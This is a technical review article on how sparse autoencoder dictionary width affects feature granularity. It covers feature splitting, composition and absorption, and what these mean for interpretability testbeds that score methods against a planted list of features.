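# Feature splitting and the choice of granularity in testbeds with planted features

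## Sparse autoencoders, planted features and the question of granularity

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain neural networks through their internal components. One of its standard tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite a larger network's internal activity as a sum of a few separately meaningful parts. The parts come from a fixed list, the dictionary, whose length the researcher chooses before training. The length affects what the entries represent. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one entry for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) in a dictionary of 512 entries. In a dictionary of 4,096 they found three: one fired mostly on letters, another on digits, and the last on strings that encode ordinary text.

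Researchers often compare such methods on testbeds with planted features. The builder picks a list of features, generates synthetic data from them, and scores each method by how closely it recovers the list. The score is easy to interpret if the data have only one correct description, but if they have several, some coarser and some finer, a method can score lower for returning a correct description that differs from the builder's.

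### Activations, features and superposition

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small model, so each activation was a 512-dimensional vector. Interpreting such a vector one neuron at a time works poorly when a neuron responds to unrelated things. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

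In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out the alternative that sparse autoencoders rely on. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog", and the network represents it as a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Part of the evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender has its own direction.

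Defining a feature is harder. Elhage and colleagues considered treating features as arbitrary functions of the input, then as properties that humans understand, and found fault with both. They worked with properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but warned against committing to any definition too early. Their definition does not fix how fine-grained a feature is, because a larger network has room for neurons that represent narrower properties.

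A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

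*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a simple case in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension. The first feature adds one to the value and the second subtracts one. Reading positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second gives the wrong answer only when both are present, because they cancel. If each feature independently appears on 5% of inputs, both are present on 0.25% of inputs.

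Researchers disagree about how much real networks use superposition. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for it, and estimates that, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts that superposition occurs in neurons but expects something like it in the residual stream, the running sum that the layers read from and add to.

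Either way, the question of granularity remains. Cammarata trained versions of an image network that differed in size by up to a factor of 300 and saw that neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts. For example, a smaller version had one car neuron, while a larger version had neurons for many specific cars.

### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate code. In a sparse autoencoder the code is long, but only a few of its entries are nonzero at a time. Each entry is a latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the two halves for an activation $a$ as

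$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It subtracts a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the input and measures how well the result matches each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which has one row per latent. The bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each match up or down, and the function $\sigma$ sets the weak ones to zero. In the simplest design, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A TopK design keeps only the $k$ largest values. A latent fires on an input when its value in $f$ is above zero.

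The right-hand equation is the decoder. Each latent has one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, sums the results and adds back the constant to give the reconstruction $\hat{a}$. Each latent therefore consists of a rule for when it fires and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction when it does.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss small:

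$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, with weight $\lambda$. A common choice for $S$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the latents. TopK designs need no penalty because they limit the number of active latents directly. Some designs add a further term to revive latents that have stopped firing. The loss has no term for meaning, so whether it favours one latent for "dog" or a set of latents for separate breeds depends only on how accurately and how sparsely each option reconstructs the activations.

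Four quantities describe the result. Dictionary width is the number of latents; Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 wide on the same 512 neurons. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance measures reconstruction,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)},$$

and equals 1 when the reconstruction is perfect. Cosine similarity compares two directions $u$ and $v$:

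$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

### Why testbeds plant features

High explained variance shows that a dictionary reconstructs the activations, but not that its latents correspond to the features the network uses, and nobody has a list of those features to compare them with. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide their work, as test loss does in most of machine learning, and found none that satisfied them. They relied instead on several signals, among them manual inspection, reconstruction error and toy models in which they knew the right answer, which they called "crucial" to their early progress.

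The toy models answer a question that a language model cannot. As Shi and colleagues explain, a direct test of recovery requires both the true directions and the true value of each feature on each sample, and a synthetic data set supplies both because its builder chose them. The basic generator, the procedure that makes the synthetic activations, is a weighted sum of planted directions plus a bias:

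$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, d_i + b.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of planted feature $i$, usually a random vector of length 1, and $c_i$ is its strength on the given sample, which is zero on most samples. The vector $b$ is the same for every sample. Because the generator has the same form as the decoder, we can compare the decoder directions directly with the $d_i$, and the samples on which each latent fires with those on which $c_i$ is above zero.

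Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their synthetic benchmark as a lower-bound test. Its features are linear directions by construction, the case sparse autoencoders are meant for, so a method that fails there is very unlikely to work on a real model. Success there is weaker evidence that a method will work on a real model. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how hierarchical those features are, so the builder has to choose these settings without a reference. Both settings affect how finely the planted features divide the data.

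### Granularity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso illustrate hierarchy with a golden retriever, which is a kind of dog, which is a kind of animal. Someone sorting sentences by subject could correctly label one about a golden retriever "animal", "dog" or "golden retriever", but each label would group it with a different set of sentences. Granularity is how finely a description divides the same activations, from a few broad features to many specific ones. It is separate from accuracy, since a latent for "dog" that fires on sentences about teapots is wrong at any level of detail.

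The levels need not form a strict hierarchy. Bricken and colleagues traced latents for mathematical and scientific text from narrow dictionaries to wide ones and saw latents merge as well as split. A description can also become more specific by combining properties. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a wide one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

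### The argument against a single planted list

The case against ranking methods by their closeness to a planted list has four premises.

1. Dictionaries of different widths describe the same activations at different levels of detail.
2. More than one of these descriptions can be correct.
3. A testbed plants one list and scores closeness to it.
4. A lower score can therefore mean a different level of detail and not an error.

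Conclusion: ranking methods by such a score is not ranking them by correctness.

The colours and shapes show how this could happen. Suppose a builder plants six directions of length 1, all at right angles, and every sample contains exactly one colour and one shape, each at strength 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every sample perfectly, the six-latent one with two active latents and the nine-latent one with one. The six-latent dictionary's directions match the planted ones with cosine similarity 1, but the nine-latent dictionary's "blue square" direction lies halfway between "blue" and "square", so its cosine similarity with either is $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71. If the builder had instead planted the nine combinations, one per sample at strength $\sqrt{2}$, the activations would be identical, but the nine-latent dictionary would match the planted directions better. One can still argue for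 the six-latent dictionary on grounds other than reconstruction, since colour and shape vary independently and it could represent a combination missing from the training data, while the nine-latent dictionary would need another latent.

The evidence on Premise 1 is mixed. The base64 latents support it, but *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Garg, Kenny Peng and Jon Kleinberg, 2026) proposes that a model has a fixed stock of atomic features and that wider dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most prevalent. The theory predicts that many features of a narrow dictionary are shared by every wider one, and that a wide enough dictionary recovers both a general feature and its special cases. Both predictions held on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents trained on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. To the extent that this pattern is general, narrow and wide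 dictionaries differ mainly in how much they cover and less in their level of detail.

Most of the disagreement concerns premise 2. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning with unlimited width would return an idealised set of "true features", which a narrower dictionary "summarises" less specifically. On that view, a coarse description can be useful and broadly accurate, but one description is still the best. Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They concluded that wider dictionaries alone are unlikely to produce such a set and that the choice of width is subjective. They remained unsure whether canonical units exist. Shi and colleagues argue more narrowly that one must say what a latent should have recovered before scoring it as an error for merging two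 features. A network may merge features that tend to occur together, and a dictionary that reproduces the merger then describes the network correctly but doesn't match the list of features used to generate the data.

Premise 3 is true of ordinary testbeds, though one list of planted features can include several levels of granularity. A builder can plant "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever" together, so that a sentence about a golden retriever activates all three. A general latent then has a planted feature to match, but the builder has still fixed which levels count and how the activation divides among them.

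On premise 4, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would resist reading low scores as differences of detail. They recommend dictionaries with fewer latents than there are planted features, and they treat the resulting mixtures of features as the problem that better methods should solve. Some mixtures surely are errors. A latent that adds a little of "golden retriever" to "teapot" because the two happened to occur together does not describe anything at a coarser level. But the premise is only that a low score can come from a difference of detail, and how much the conclusion matters in practice depends on how often this happens. If most low scores came from mixtures like the one above, or from latents that miss whole parts of the data, the ranking would still follow correctness fairly closely and misplace only the occasional dictionary.

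## What changes when a dictionary grows

The first comparisons between narrow and wide dictionaries showed two different changes. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues described the base64 case as feature splitting, in which several specific latents in the wider dictionary replaced one general latent. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained much wider dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They found latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller dictionary did not represent.

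A dictionary with one latent for all base64 text describes that text coarsely, but a dictionary that doesn't represent a chemical element is incomplete, so giving it a lower score in a testbed is justified. Only the base64 case supports premise 1, that dictionaries of different widths describe the same activations at different levels of detail.

Simple counts cannot show whether a larger dictionary has split broad latents into rarer ones or added latents for rare things that smaller dictionaries missed. Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Over this 128-fold increase, the mean squared error of the reconstruction fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0, the average number of latents that fire on each token, rose only from 35.2 to 43.9. The average latent therefore fired on about one token in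 22 in the narrowest dictionary and one in 2,240 in the widest, a drop that either splitting or added latents would produce.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

To separate the two explanations, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one dictionary into another, a method they call SAE stitching. They added a latent from a wide dictionary to a narrow one and measured the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the narrow dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the narrow dictionary was already reconstructing that part of the activation, and the stitched dictionary now includes it twice.

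Suppose an activation is the direction "dog" at strength 1, and the narrow dictionary reconstructs it perfectly. Adding a "golden retriever" latent with almost the same direction makes the reconstruction about twice as long as it should be and raises the squared error from 0 to about 1. Also removing the "dog" latent brings the error back down. A latent like this is therefore useful only as a replacement for the old one.

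Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sort them by direction. For each latent $i$ of the wide dictionary, they find the most similar decoder direction in the narrow one and call the latent novel if

$$\max_j \cos\big(w_i^{\text{wide}},\, w_j^{\text{narrow}}\big) < \theta.$$

Otherwise they call it a reconstruction latent. After exploratory analysis, they set $\theta$ to 0.7 for GPT-2 and to 0.4 for two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

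They then turned the 768-latent GPT-2 dictionary into the 12,288-latent one through four doublings, each in two steps. First they added the novel latents one by one, which raised L0 because more latents could fire. Then they grouped the reconstruction latents with the narrow latents they resembled, and replaced the narrow latents in each group with the wide ones. This lowered L0 on average, because the wide dictionary represents the same content with fewer latents active at a time. Both steps reduced the error on average, so each doubling added some new content and some finer or more economical versions of the old.

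The first doubling added a good deal of new content, since 657 of the wider dictionary's 1,536 latents (about 43%) had no close match in the narrower one. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest directions in the narrow dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The narrow dictionary's error averaged 3.29 on inputs where this latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere, a gap of 0.59. The wider dictionary's gap was half as large. The pattern was similar when averaged over all 657 latents. A narrow dictionary thus does worse on specific kinds of input, as expected if it lacks latents for them.

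The threshold is only a rough guide. The "blue square" direction, at 0.71 from each of its parts, would just count as a reconstruction latent in GPT-2. An equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.58 with each and would count as novel, although it contains nothing new. Leask and colleagues compared the threshold with the error test for the two narrowest dictionaries. They added each latent separately, and latents below 0.7 tended to lower the error. Most of the 657 therefore probably add information, but the exact share depends on the threshold chosen.

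### Breaking latents into other latents

Leask and colleagues found that some reconstruction latents resembled several latents from the narrow dictionary. If the wide dictionary had only split narrow latents, each reconstruction latent should have resembled just one, its parent. The finding suggested that the wide dictionary was also combining features, as in the "blue square" example.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents can be decomposed further by training a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder whose training data are the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, the meta-SAE reconstructed each latent's direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents and explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists,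 famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of a similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse. So one can often approximate a wide dictionary's latents by adding up latents from a narrow one.

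To check that the decompositions made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent. The model had to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 randomly sampled latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options described random latents. For example, a description of an Einstein latent might appear with one about rugby, but rarely with one about another German physicist.

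This limits what the experiment can show about Einstein. "Famous", "German" and "scientist" also apply to Max Planck, so those latents alone could not distinguish the two. The difference may lie in the 44.5% of the variance that the meta-latents leave unexplained, in which case the Einstein latent would combine familiar features with new information. Leask and colleagues have good evidence that many latents in wide dictionaries can be decomposed, but weaker evidence that such latents add nothing to a narrow dictionary.

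### Three changes under one name

The results above involve three changes that happen as a dictionary grows, with different consequences for a narrow dictionary. Researchers often call all of them "splitting".

| Change | What the wide dictionary has | Example | How the narrow dictionary compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | A latent for something the narrow dictionary did not represent | "Make sure" in GPT-2 | It misses part of the data |
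| Subdivision | Several specific latents in place of a general one | Base64 letters, digits and encoded text | It draws fewer distinctions |
| Composition | One latent for features that occur together | "Blue square" | It needs more active latents for the same input |

A growing dictionary can show subdivision, composition and new information all at once. Whether a new latent counts as subdivision or composition depends on what else the narrow dictionary contains. A latent for digits in base64 text looks like a subdivision of "base64", but if the narrow dictionary also has a latent for digits in general, it could equally be called a composition of "base64" and "digit". Similarly, "blue square" is both a kind of blue thing and a kind of square. Under either description, the narrow dictionary already covers the content, so premise 1 holds. The premise fails for new information because the narrow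 dictionary covers less of the content.

A parent latent sometimes remains in the dictionary alongside its children. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on vectors representing the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and, separately, 153,000 computer science papers. They compared dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents by matching each latent in a larger dictionary to the most similar one in a smaller dictionary. Some latents split into narrower topics, while others recurred at several sizes. Within a single dictionary, they also found groups they call feature families, in which a general latent fires often and more specific latents that share its theme fire less often. The theory of Garg, Peng and Kleinberg predicts that coarse and fine levels will coexist in this way in wide enough dictionaries.

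It is hard to tell how much of the change was splitting, for two reasons. The matching method gives every latent a nearest neighbour, however distant, so even a latent for an entirely new topic receives a "parent". The number of active latents per abstract also rose with width, from 16 to 32 to 64, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. In separate runs with the number of active latents held fixed, O'Neill and colleagues found that the error fell as a power of the width, with an exponent between 0.12 and 0.18, so each doubling removed about 8 to 12% of the remaining error. The decline was smooth, with no sign of a width at which the dictionary is complete.

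### Methods that leave extra room unused

If a network had a natural level of detail, a good method might stop splitting features once it reached that level, however large the dictionary. Sparse autoencoders generally keep splitting them, but this could result from how researchers train them. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that it does. Braun and colleagues inserted the autoencoder's reconstruction into GPT-2 Small, ran the rest of the model, and trained the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activations themselves. An autoencoder trained this way gains nothing by representing distinctions that don't affect the predictions.

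Braun and colleagues started all their dictionaries with 46,080 latents and compared versions that harmed the model's predictions about equally. The ordinary dictionary ended up with roughly 26,000 latents in use and an L0 of 69, while the end-to-end one had 22,000 and an L0 of 28. A third version, which also had to preserve the activations of later layers, had only 15,000 latents in use and an L0 of 37, and did slightly less harm. The ordinary dictionary's directions were also more tightly clustered. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.17 higher than in the end-to-end version and 0.04 higher than in the third. Since split latents tend to point in similar directions, Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that the ordinary dictionary had split more. The evidence is indirect, because two latents can point in similar directions and still mean different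 things. Still, the model and layer were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the training objective.

A more striking result comes from a method that decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied adversarial parameter decomposition to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents,

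$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\top}.$$

Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activation points along $v_c$ and outputs a proportional amount of $u_c$. A second network learns to estimate which subcomponents matter for the output on each token, and the training loss favours decompositions in which few matter at once.

The researcher sets the number of available subcomponents in advance, as with dictionary width. The main decomposition had 38,912. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it with half, twice and four times as many and counted the live subcomponents, those active at least once per million tokens. The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, and sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. For comparison, they trained transcoders, sparse dictionaries that imitate what a layer of neurons computes, with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. The number of live latents grew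 almost in proportion to the width. Comparing the latents' directions indicated that the transcoders were splitting existing latents rather than finding new features.

Parameter decomposition discourages feature splitting because its training tests what happens when inactive pieces are switched on. A sparse autoencoder's latent can fit one narrow context and stay inactive everywhere else, and training never tests what would happen if it were active elsewhere. In parameter decomposition, the model has to keep working when the subcomponents marked as unimportant are switched on or off, fully or partly, in any combination, and an optimiser searches for the combinations that do the most damage. If the method split one mechanism into ten specialised pieces and marked only one as important on each input, switching the other nine back on would make the output too large and point it in the wrong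 direction. This would raise the loss, so training would discourage the split.

The two kinds of decomposition behaved very differently on the same model, which is good evidence that the steady growth in live latents comes from the method. It is weaker evidence that the model has about 7,000 parts. Even the smallest run had 19,456 subcomponents available, almost three times as many as it used, so the experiment didn't test what happens when there are too few. The decomposition was also imperfect. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute.

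The level of detail still depends on a setting, too. One term in the loss encourages the method to separate unrelated mechanisms that share a subcomponent. If a subcomponent matters on $s$ tokens in a batch, the term charges approximately

$$s \log_2(1 + s).$$

For large $s$, replacing a subcomponent that matters on $s$ tokens with two that matter on $s/2$ tokens each lowers the penalty by about $s$. Bushnaq and colleagues report that if the weight on this term is too low, the method tends to return fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. The requirement that the subcomponents still work under arbitrary switching limits how finely a higher weight can divide them, but the researcher still has to choose the weight. Even a perfect count of the subcomponents in a model's weights would not settle how finely to describe its activations, because one mechanism can act on many kinds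 of input.

### Individual neurons

Researchers can avoid choosing a width by interpreting the model's own neurons, whose number its designers fixed. The case for this approach became much stronger in late 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model that sends each token through a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and found that most neurons have only one role or one that far outweighs the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell text that activates that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

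Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, promotes the name "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its output is the same in both cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This resembles the Einstein decomposition, except that the parts belong to the model and not to a second dictionary.

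Working without a trained dictionary has some drawbacks in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

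Granularity still depends on size. The car neuron in Cammarata's image networks split as the networks grew, and a sparsity penalty cannot explain that, because no sparse autoencoder was involved. Something like splitting therefore happens in models themselves, but it depends on the size of the model, not of a dictionary. A trained model has a fixed number of car neurons, whereas one can keep training wider dictionaries on it indefinitely.

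Language models also use more neurons as they grow, though researchers have yet to show that this reflects finer concepts. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The extra neurons could be making finer distinctions, representing things the smaller models ignore, or carrying out more steps of computation.

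Even when the units are fixed, there is still a choice about how finely to describe each one. Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as a single concept. Cammarata's 90% estimate also depends on how many weak activations are included and on whether, for example, closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. The "John" neuron has one job if it is described as promoting a name, but two if it is described as identifying a person.

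## Why sparse training favours finer latents

When a latent splits in a wider dictionary, the new latents may follow distinctions in the data, such as the one between letters and digits in base64 text. But the training loss measures only the accuracy and sparsity of the reconstruction, and narrow latents can improve both even where the data contain no finer categories. So a split is poor evidence for premise 2, that more than one description is correct.

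### The cost of a blue square

In the example of the three colours and three shapes, the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries reconstruct every sample equally well, so only the sparsity penalty separates them. For a blue square, the six-latent dictionary has two latents active at strength 1, and the L1 norm is $1 + 1 = 2$. The nine-latent dictionary has one:

$$d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

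The fraction on the right is the "blue square" direction, scaled to length 1. The latent fires at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the L1 norm is about 1.41, which is 29% lower than the norm of 2 with separate latents. Researchers usually fix the length of decoder directions at 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and reducing the strengths.

This calculation doesn't depend on how often blue things are square. If colour and shape are independent, each combination appears in one sample in nine, and the saving is the same each time it appears. Leask and colleagues also note that the penalty encourages combinations of independent features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes latents like "red triangle", and the fragmentation of broad concepts, to sparsity pressure.

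Giving each combination its own latent takes more latents than representing colours and shapes separately, and the gap grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 latents instead of 20. A dictionary with 20 latents would have to leave out most combinations, and each one it included would help on only 1% of samples, whereas a latent for a single colour helps on 10%. Width therefore limits how far a dictionary can favour combinations over single features.

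Combination latents can reduce the sparsity penalty even when colour and shape vary in strength. Suppose a sample has "blue" at strength 1 and "square" at 0.5. With separate latents, the penalty is 1.5. A dictionary that also has a "blue square" latent can reconstruct the sample exactly by activating that latent at 0.71 and "blue" at 0.5, which lowers the penalty to 1.21.

TopK designs have no L1 penalty, but a tight limit on active latents has a similar effect. With $k = 2$, both dictionaries reconstruct the original coloured shapes perfectly. With $k = 1$, the nine-latent dictionary still does, but the six-latent dictionary has to leave out either the colour or the shape, which gives a squared error of 1. *C²R* (2026) proves for a pair of latents that, at equal reconstruction quality, both L1 and TopK strictly favour splitting and absorption over keeping the features apart.

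In absorption, a general latent doesn't fire where a more specific latent does, and the specific latent also includes the general feature's direction. Suppose a golden retriever activates the features "dog" and "golden retriever", each at strength 1 and at right angles. With two separate latents, the sparsity penalty is 2. If the "golden retriever" latent instead points halfway between the two directions and the "dog" latent doesn't fire, the penalty is 1.41. The dictionary still has only two latents, whereas the coloured shapes needed three extra for the same reduction. The penalty can therefore distort a hierarchy even in a narrow dictionary.

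### Composed features in a toy network

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces combinations. Their data had two sets of two features, which can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. Each sample contained one feature from each set, and all four pairs were equally likely. They trained a small network to compress the samples into two dimensions. It stored the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along the other. Anders and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the compressed activations.

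When colour and shape always had the same strength, the autoencoders mostly learned directions near the diagonals, which represent pairs. Of the five training runs shown for one setting, only one found any planted feature. When the strengths varied independently, the autoencoders learned the pairs more cleanly, at nearly all the learning rates and penalty weights tested. There are four pairs and four single features, so learning the pairs took no extra latents.

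A reader objected in the comments that the activations in the first version all lie exactly on the diagonals, so the pairs are the natural description of that data. Anders agreed. The reader made the same objection to the second version, where the activations fill a square, on the grounds that a square varies most along its diagonals. That is a mistake, because a uniformly filled square has the same variance in every direction. The L1 penalty still favours the diagonals, though. For a point $(x, y)$ with both coordinates between $-1$ and 1, latents along the axes cost $|x| + |y|$, which averages 1. Latents along the diagonals cost

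$$\frac{|x+y|}{\sqrt2} + \frac{|x-y|}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt{2}\,\max(|x|, |y|),$$

which averages about 0.94.

In a third version, three samples in four contained only a colour or only a shape. More autoencoders found the planted features, but success was still unreliable and didn't depend consistently on the settings. The penalty cannot explain these failures, because it now favours the planted features. With exact reconstruction and independent strengths, the average penalty is about 0.63 for the axes and 0.77 for the diagonals. Training probably got stuck instead. Demian Till, whose earlier post on whether autoencoders find "true features" had prompted the experiments, pointed out in the comments that many runs in the first version had failed to reach the best solution even by their own training objective. Till suggested that training might get stuck in poor local solutions because the problem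 was so small.

Anders and colleagues also tried Till's proposal to penalise similar decoder directions. This did not help, because the diagonals are at right angles to each other, just as the axes are.

They predict that autoencoders will learn the single features instead when the sets are larger. With $n$ features in each set, there are $2n$ single features but $n^2$ pairs, so each pair becomes rare as $n$ grows. They leave open what happens when two particular features nearly always occur together. The prediction makes sense for a dictionary with about as many latents as there are features. With room for all $n^2$ pairs, the autoencoder could again represent a pair with one active latent instead of two, as with the blue square.

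### A binary attribute in ten pieces

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a harder-to-interpret split in a real model, GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name to predict, the repeated name, and position, which has only two possible values because it records which of the two names comes first.

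They had evidence that this description suits the model. For every value of every attribute, they averaged the activations of the sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average, which gave one vector per value. Adding the vectors for a sentence's three values to the overall average approximated its activation well enough for the model to do the task. They could also change one attribute in the model's computation without disturbing the others by swapping one vector for another.

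Sparse autoencoders trained on the same kind of sentences divided position much more finely. Makelov and colleagues found that in one of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, the autoencoders consistently split position into many latents, often ten or more. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with the same position value. The groups hardly overlapped, and none had a clear meaning.

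These latents could have represented something else. The model also uses the repeated names at this head. Makelov and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents there with a wide range of settings, and none had reasonably accurate latents for more than about a tenth of those names. The autoencoders therefore drew extra distinctions within one attribute while largely missing another.

One explanation is overfitting, in which the latents reflect accidents of a particular training run or data set. Makelov and colleagues tested this by comparing position latents across runs with different random seeds and across runs on different training data. In both comparisons the latents were more similar than chance would predict, so overfitting is not the whole explanation. They add that the split does not necessarily mean the autoencoder failed, because a two-valued position attribute may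 not belong to the best sparse description of the model's internal states. In the 2024 version of the paper, they also warn that fundamentally different sets of attributes could fit the model as well as theirs.

### Splitting noise

To see whether such a split needs any finer structure in the data, Makelov and colleagues built a data set that has none. Each sample is a point in 100 dimensions:

$$a = \pm\mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \|\mu\| = 2, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{100}).$$

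The sign is positive or negative with equal probability, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 1 in every direction. The samples form two overlapping clouds, and one can tell which cloud a sample came from more than 95% of the time. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing towards the centre of each cloud.

For each weight on the L1 penalty, Makelov and colleagues searched for the encoder settings that gave this two-latent dictionary its lowest loss. They compared it with an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents. They drew the encoder directions for this larger dictionary at random from the same two clouds, scaled them by a constant, and used the same directions at length 1 for the decoder. They fixed all the encoder biases at the same value, so they only had to tune the scaling constant for each penalty weight.

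The random dictionary had a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary at every penalty weight up to about 7. At higher weights, the best two-latent dictionary fired on fewer than 2% of samples, so there was little to compare. When Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders with many latents on this data, the autoencoders also used many of those latents. Overfitting cannot explain the random dictionary's advantage, because the researchers built it independently of any training sample and estimated the loss it would have on unlimited data.

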